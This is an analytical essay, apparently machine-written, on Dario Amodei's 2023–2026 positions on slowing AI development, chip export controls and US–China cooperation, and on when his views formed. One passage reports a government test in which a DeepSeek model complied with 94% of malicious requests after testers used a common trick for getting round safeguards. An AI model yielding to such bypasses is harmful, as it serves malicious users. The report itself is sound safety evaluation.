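Amodei said that companies should keep training models under the plan, but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they were safe. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it well. He dismissed earlier calls for a pause because nobody could have used the time. He wrote that studying the safety of 2023 models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

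Amodei had not become softer on China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that he wanted the government to withhold advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, and that he urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He also asked for tighter security around model weights. None of this was new. Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026) reported that he told CBS News that week that he had "a hawkish position on China".

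In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into proposals for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for compulsory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and for measures to control the pace of AI and stop it from fully taking over its own development. He summarised the international step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

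In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reported that Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, and argued that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. thezvi agreed, but wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would indicate whether China is the real obstacle to a pause, because Amodei also gave other objections, including the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

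### Can the lead pay for the slowdown?

Amodei's argument in September 2026 has the same structure as the one in his Senate testimony, that a national lead would give America breathing room to impose safety rules. He had also made a version of it in early 2025, and Anthropic used the phrase "breathing room" again in its May 2026 paper on competition with China. But what he wanted to use a lead for changed considerably.

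| Date | What he said about speed | What the lead was for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Strict standards might cause a substantial slowdown, which might be necessary | Imposing safety rules on American companies |
| October 2024 | Democracies should scale quickly | Military superiority and a bargain with other countries |
| January 2026 | Substantial slowing is untenable; slight moderation is possible | A buffer to spend on building AI carefully |
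| September 2026 | Companies must slow down without stopping | A year or two more to make AI safe |

In 2023 he was prepared to accept a slowdown as a side effect, but in 2026 he was asking for one. His remark that slowing down made little sense in 2023 is also hard to reconcile with his Senate testimony that year, in which he said a substantial slowdown might be necessary. He could plausibly reply that he was criticising an immediate pause, whereas his testimony concerned rules for more dangerous models that he expected within a few years. Still, a reader of the September essay wouldn't guess that he had once told Congress a slowdown might be needed.

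The New Indian Express complained that he was asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Slowing down would by itself shrink the lead, but America could still do both if denying China chips delayed China more than the slowdown delayed America.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. It compares them to a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding close behind another. Chinese companies copy the outputs of American models, use methods that Americans have already shown to work, and hear about new ideas from papers and gossip, so they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down.

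If American companies halved their pace while China's laboratories kept going at full speed, China would gain six months on them every year. The Chinese laboratories would catch up after about 13 months if they could keep their present speed without American work to follow, or after about 27 months if they had to do for themselves everything they now borrow. By then, American companies would have delayed their own progress by between 6 and 14 months. The true figure probably lies in between, since China would keep what it had already copied but would find new advances harder to make.

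Amodei wants an extra year or two. On these estimates, the present lead might just allow one year, which would use up the whole lead. Two years would require a much larger lead, or for China to slow down as well. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead would cover the extra time, but only if the government first closed the loopholes and the lead then grew as much as the company hopes.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about the choice governments actually face. It concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead by slowing down, but not necessarily all of it, so it could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. It also considers requiring companies to wait longer before releasing each new model. This would deprive Chinese laboratories of fresh models to learn from, so the real gap might not shrink. But the rule wouldn't address Amodei's main fear, which is AI that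 builds better AI. That happens inside the laboratory, and a company could keep improving an unreleased model for the whole six months.

At Davos in January, Amodei had said that a slowdown agreement with geopolitical adversaries would be very hard to enforce. But if America stopped selling them chips, he argued, the race would be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out. He combines restraint with rivalry by seeking to replace a race between governments, which nobody can regulate, with one between companies that American law can regulate.

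The plan works only if the government accepts both the chip controls and the slowdown. President Trump shared Amodei's aim of keeping China behind, but he rejected the slowdown within days, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Chip controls alone are much easier for an administration to support than both together. Amodei's campaign could therefore help America gain a larger lead and use it to develop AI faster.

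### Why would China agree?

Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while America withholds the chips China wants most. Anthropic's May paper offers one justification, that America has more influence over Chinese safety practices when it is far ahead. As evidence that those practices need improving, the paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

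A large lead gives America leverage only if it is willing to offer something in return. Keeping export controls in place rules out the most obvious offer, which is access to chips. If China gets no chips whether or not it cooperates, the controls give it no reason to cooperate. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten it with throttling to get a mutual deal. Such a threat can influence China because America can withdraw it, whereas Amodei's controls are meant to stay.

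The difficulty is greatest for the agreement that matters most to him. Suppose China is a year behind and both countries agree to halve their pace. China remains just as far behind in capability and has to wait longer for any chance to overtake. It would probably sign only if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared staying second. The New Indian Express describes a model of the race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that reaches a similar conclusion. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but having fewer chips doesn't make it stop.

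Chip denial still has some use despite that result, because a follower with fewer chips sprints more slowly. But the result suggests that America should put much more effort into showing Beijing what has gone wrong in American laboratories. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with China.

Checking an agreement would be hard too. Amodei took his speed limit for self-improving AI from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but neither government is likely to let the other's experts work inside its best laboratories.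 The lowest level of his plan is more promising, because both governments have an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists, and China could agree to help without accepting second place.

Tighter controls could also provoke retaliation. NDTV noted that China had agreed, as part of a trade truce, to keep supplying rare earths, which American companies need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington had to be careful now that Beijing had stronger ways to retaliate, and that America's AI boom relied on many Chinese components for data centres.

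### The Chinese response and Hassabis's alternative

China's state-backed Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the essay's language hostile and groundless. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to competition from cheap Chinese open models. China's foreign ministry called for an "open, inclusive" approach and an end to "fear-mongering and confrontation". Alberto attributes the "Cold War playbook" remark to President Xi in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but it appears to come from the newspaper.

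Chinese state media would probably have attacked almost any American plan that included export controls, so this response is weak evidence of what the government might accept in private. But the security dilemma predicts this reaction, since Amodei says openly that he wants to keep China behind. In a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, the policy adviser Falcucci thought it unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. He suggested starting with what both sides stand to lose.

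Hassabis comes closer to that approach. He supported Amodei's September proposals and has said he would prefer a slower pace. But he has long argued that AI will cross every border, so the United States and China need to agree on at least minimum standards for using it safely. His case doesn't depend on which country is ahead, because a shared test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would protect both.

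The weakness of his approach is that minimum standards do nothing about the dangers Amodei fears most. China could meet every standard and still use AI to repress its people or dominate its neighbours. Amodei's approach addresses those dangers but gives China less reason to sign anything. The two can be combined, as long as the standards don't require either side to fall behind. Later in September the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in a footnote to his November essay. The United States gave up no export controls to get the hotline, which suggests that China will cooperate on small matters while the controls stay in place, though China had not agreed to slow down.

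## Was the 2024 position an update, an old conviction or something else?

When Amodei decided in September 2026 that AI companies should slow down, he said what had changed his mind, but he gave no such explanation for the entente strategy in 2024. He called it his "current guess" in the essay without saying how long he had held that view or what had led him to it, so readers have to infer both from what he said before and afterwards.

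### Four explanations and what each predicts

Four explanations are plausible, and each makes different predictions about the record.

- Chinese progress in 2024 changed his mind. In that case he should have been less worried about China before then, and he should mention Chinese models when he explains his position. His demands should also grow as China gets closer to the frontier.
- He already held the view and published it in 2024. His earlier statements should then contain the same ideas, perhaps in fewer words, and he should have had some reason for not spelling them out.
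- He came to expect powerful AI sooner, which made an old worry urgent. His forecasts should then have moved to earlier dates not long before the essay.
- Commercial interest or Washington politics shaped what he said. His positions should then suit Anthropic or his audience, and change when their interests change.

All four explanations could be true at once. Someone might fear AI-powered autocracy for years, say little while powerful AI seems distant, and speak up once a Chinese company looks capable and US policymakers are ready to listen. The parts of the strategy may also have different origins, so it helps to know when Amodei first stated each one publicly.

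| Claim in the essay | Date | Earliest public statement found | Before 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI will shift power between nations | 25 July 2023 | Amodei's Senate testimony | Yes |
| Democracies must be ahead, to set the terms | 25 July 2023 for an American lead; October 2024 for democracies setting the terms | Amodei's Senate testimony; Amodei's essay | Partly |
| The chip supply chain is the lever | 25 July 2023 | Amodei's Senate testimony | Yes |
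| The coalition should scale quickly | October 2024 | Amodei's essay | No |
| A coalition of democracies should act together | October 2024 | Amodei's essay | No |
| The coalition needs military superiority | October 2024 | Amodei's essay | No |
| Countries share the benefits in return for support | October 2024 | Amodei's essay | No |
| Isolated rivals accept the coalition's terms | October 2024 | Amodei's essay | No |

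These are dates of publication, so he may have believed any of the claims earlier, and an overlooked podcast could move some of the dates back. By 2023 he had said why the balance of power mattered and how to influence it. The five claims that first appear in the essay are about what a coalition should do with its advantage.

### Did Chinese progress change his mind?

The essay offers little support for this explanation, because its section on geopolitics doesn't cite any Chinese advances in AI. This is only moderate evidence against the explanation, since an essay about how well things could go is an unlikely place to review Chinese laboratories' work.

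A later interview is more informative. Schneider (2025) published it in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. When Schneider asked what people should reassess, Amodei replied that Anthropic had been "tracking DeepSeek for a long time". He said Anthropic had considered DeepSeek probably the most capable developer in China for over a year, and that this had informed its view of how things would evolve. Anthropic was therefore watching DeepSeek by early February 2024 at the latest, at least eight months before the essay.

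So Chinese progress could have influenced what he wrote. DeepSeek is less likely to have led him to support chip controls, because Liang Wenfeng founded the company in July 2023, the same month Amodei asked the Senate to secure the chip supply chain. Amodei also had a reason to sound unsurprised in February 2025. Investors had just begun to wonder whether American laboratories were losing their lead, and saying that R1 had shocked him would have added to their doubts.

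Amodei described the release mainly as an update for other people. He said the news for those only now noticing DeepSeek was that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier. He repeated what he had already said about the falling cost of training and the arrival of powerful AI in 2026 or 2027. But he did place more importance on the chip controls, having written days earlier that DeepSeek's releases made them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". If R1 could make the controls seem more important to him within a week, DeepSeek's weaker models of 2024 could have had a smaller effect of the same kind.

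Still, the policy he recommended hardly depends on how well China is doing in AI. He wanted to deny China chips in the summer of 2023, when he thought the United States was substantially ahead, and again in 2025, when DeepSeek had nearly caught up. It seems that no news about Chinese models would persuade him to drop the controls. But he told ChinaTalk that his view "would be completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path over the previous 10 or 15 years. He objects to the Chinese system of government, which didn't change in 2024.

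### An old conviction, or a memory of one

Schneider also asked how someone who had warned about AI races came to support export controls. Amodei said he had felt for a long time that keeping the United States ahead of China was very important. He added that this was "not anything new", only the first time he was talking about it.

In his Senate testimony, which BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported, Amodei had already argued for keeping an American lead. He and Pottinger had also named China in the Wall Street Journal only a month before the interview. He said more plainly in the interview than before that staying ahead is in tension with being careful. Laboratories that accelerate have less time for safety, while export controls offer a way to widen the lead without giving up that time.

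The tension may explain why he had said so little about China. Many people who worry about AI safety believe that talk of beating China starts a dangerous race, and Anthropic drew much of its early support from them. If Amodei privately wanted an American lead, he had reason to talk about testing and biological weapons instead. This is an inference, since he hasn't given it as his reason.

Amodei offered one more piece of evidence that he had long held this view. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 anticipated security strict enough to stop a state from stealing a model, and he told ChinaTalk that competition between the United States and China was a large part of what the company had in mind. The policy fits what he had told the Senate about theft, but he gave this explanation of the motive 17 months later, when he was campaigning for export controls. A 2023 memo that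 named China would be much better evidence.

The testimony shows that "a long time" goes back at least to July 2023. His statements from 2017 and 2018 don't show that it goes back any further, and he didn't mention China when he later explained why he had founded Anthropic.

### Did he come to expect powerful AI sooner?

In July 2023 Amodei told senators that AI might produce extraordinary insights across much of science and engineering within two to three years (mid-2025 to mid-2026). By October 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, a date that *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (Losey, 2024) also reports. The two forecasts aren't for exactly the same thing, but nothing suggests that he had moved the date earlier, and if anything he had moved it back by some months.

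In 2026, Patel asked Amodei what his biggest update had been in the three years since their first interview. Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced "about as I expected", give or take a year or two. That is a large error on a forecast of two or three years, so his forecast may have changed in ways he didn't mention. But he didn't describe a sudden shortening of it in 2024, which this explanation requires.

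The start of 2026 was two and a half years away when Amodei testified and less than 15 months away when he published the essay. That could have made him feel more urgency even if he had learned nothing new about the date. The effect could have been especially strong on his demand that democracies scale quickly, because new data centres take years to plan and build.

A change in Amodei's forecast is more useful for explaining why he said so little about national power in 2017 but had begun to raise it by 2023. The scaling laws he helped to measure in 2019 and 2020 could have caused that change, but it doesn't explain the difference between 2023 and 2024.

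### Who gains from the controls?

Chinese commentators and some American investors have accused Amodei of protecting Anthropic's market, most loudly after his September 2026 essay on slowing down. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reprinted a Global Times article in which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technologies to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage.

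Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, offered a broader explanation. He said that once people believe AI will decide the future of nations, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. That gives the company more influence over policy, raises the barriers to competitors and increases its valuation. The article also quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Both newspapers belong to the Chinese Communist Party, which wants the controls to end, but that bias doesn't make the criticisms wrong.

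Amodei's own remarks support part of the critics' case. He told ChinaTalk that a model's strength accounts for about 80 to 90% of how much it matters as a competitor, whether or not anyone can download it. By that reasoning, if chip controls weaken Chinese models, they also help Anthropic sell Claude. The Decoder reported that critics also point to the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and its work with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Anthropic announced the Palantir partnership in November 2024, a month after Amodei urged democracies to seek military superiority through AI.

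However, the commercial explanation fits 2026 better than 2024. Chinese models were much less of a threat to Anthropic's sales in October 2024, three months before R1. The Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in the September 2026 essay, whereas the geopolitical section of the 2024 essay mentions it once. A few paragraphs near the end of a long essay on medicine and poverty were also a poor way to harm Chinese competitors or impress Washington.

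Palihapitiya's accusation about open source is also overstated. Amodei had already rejected a ban on open-weight models, as Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing*, even though a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. The testing he called for could still burden the developers of these models.

### What costly acts can show

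Amodei and Anthropic have also acted in ways that seem to go against their commercial interests. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei attacked the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Storyboard18 noted that Nvidia supplied the processors that run Anthropic's models on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, and that it had announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic also says it gave up revenue when it barred Chinese-owned customers in September 2025.

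Acting against one's own interests is better evidence of sincerity than words, because people who don't mean what they say are less willing to do it. Suppose you think it's equally likely that an executive sincerely fears Chinese AI or only wants protection from competitors. If a sincere executive would give speeches about the danger 95% of the time, and an insincere one 80% of the time, hearing a speech raises the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 54%. But if a sincere executive would publicly attack a major investor's business 60% of the time, and an insincere one only 10% of the time, seeing such an attack raises the chance from 50% to 86%.

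Those figures are invented, and the real acts probably hurt Anthropic less than they seem to. If an H200 can't go to China, an American company might use it. Barring Chinese-owned customers makes it harder for them to distil Claude, and only Anthropic knows how much revenue it lost by barring them. Nvidia had good reason to put up with criticism from a company whose growth creates demand for its chips. So these acts make it unlikely that Amodei is merely pretending, but they don't rule out commercial interest as one of several motives.

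These sacrifices also don't show when he formed his belief. He and Anthropic made them 11 and 15 months after the essay, and someone who became worried about China in 2020 would have acted the same way as someone who became worried in January 2025 because of R1. To date the belief, we would need a similar sacrifice from before 2024. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 doesn't count, because it concerned a race between companies.

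Washington politics seems to have influenced Amodei's arguments more than his beliefs. He told ChinaTalk that opponents of American AI laws often warned that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". He needed an answer to it if he wanted Congress to regulate AI, and chip controls gave him one. This motive was political but not cynical, and he had already used the same answer in his Senate testimony. He also kept asking for strict controls after President Trump relaxed them, which he probably would not have done if he were just following opinion in Washington.

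### A plan that others were already discussing

None of the four explanations accounts very well for the claims that first appear in the essay. A simpler possibility is that Amodei had an old worry and adopted a newer plan for dealing with it. Tegmark wrote in *The Hopium Wars* that the strategy was gaining support among people working on national security, AI safety and technology, and that some of them privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". In a footnote, Amodei credits a RAND paper with roughly the same strategy. He would have been less likely to write that if he had worked out the whole plan by himself years before.

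Corr (2025), a political scientist who welcomed the strategy, thought the idea of deterring autocracies with military AI was an old one. But in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody before Amodei had proposed offering autocracies AI's benefits in exchange for peace and then using the same technology to defeat their censorship. Corr may be right that combining the two was new, but Aschenbrenner had already published a proposal to offer AI's benefits in exchange for peace.

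In February 2025 Amodei described the plan rather differently to ChinaTalk. He said American companies could rent time on their models to China for purposes such as developing cancer drugs or producing energy more efficiently, and refuse requests about weapons. He said this trade "should happen" and didn't make it conditional on China giving up the competition. He also doubted that a plan to crush America's adversaries would work. In the long run, he said, the world would need some kind of international governance of AI, which he hoped the United States would negotiate from a position of strength.

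In the interview, Amodei may have been explaining what he had meant all along, since the essay also ends with rivals sharing the benefits. But the essay offers those benefits in exchange for political support, whereas in the interview he was willing to sell some of them to China without it. People who have held a detailed plan for years don't usually relax its main condition within four months.

### How old is each claim?

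The evidence supports a different verdict for each claim:

1. The view that powerful AI will shift power between nations is almost certainly older than 2024. He had told the Senate so, and he had worried in 2017 about what a hostile state might do with AGI.
2. The view that democracies must be ahead is very likely an old one in the narrower form of an American lead. He probably came to put more weight on the threat from autocracies during 2023 and 2024, though he may only have become more willing to talk about it.
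3. His support for denying chips is certainly older than the essay. It may not be much older than his testimony, since the method only became practical as training runs grew.
4. The demand to scale quickly is the most likely to have been a real change of mind, since in 2023 he was hoping that companies or governments would hold back. Chinese progress and the approach of 2026 are both plausible causes, but he named neither, and he reversed the demand in 2026.
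5. He probably took up the idea of a coalition of democracies in 2024, when Altman, Aschenbrenner and others were proposing one. There is moderate evidence for this, because he had talked about governments acting together in 2023 but hadn't limited the group to democracies.
6. It's unclear how long he had wanted military superiority. He had expressed the matching fear, that hostile states would gain a military advantage, by April 2024. He could have gone from that fear to the recommendation in an afternoon, or have held both for years.
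7. The offer of benefits in return for support was probably a recent addition that he had borrowed or developed with others. He had shown concern for poor countries before, but hadn't asked for anything in return.
8. The hope that isolated rivals would accept the coalition's terms is the least likely to have been an old conviction. He hedged it heavily in the essay, and by 2026 he expected the coalition to have to contain the regimes that refused.
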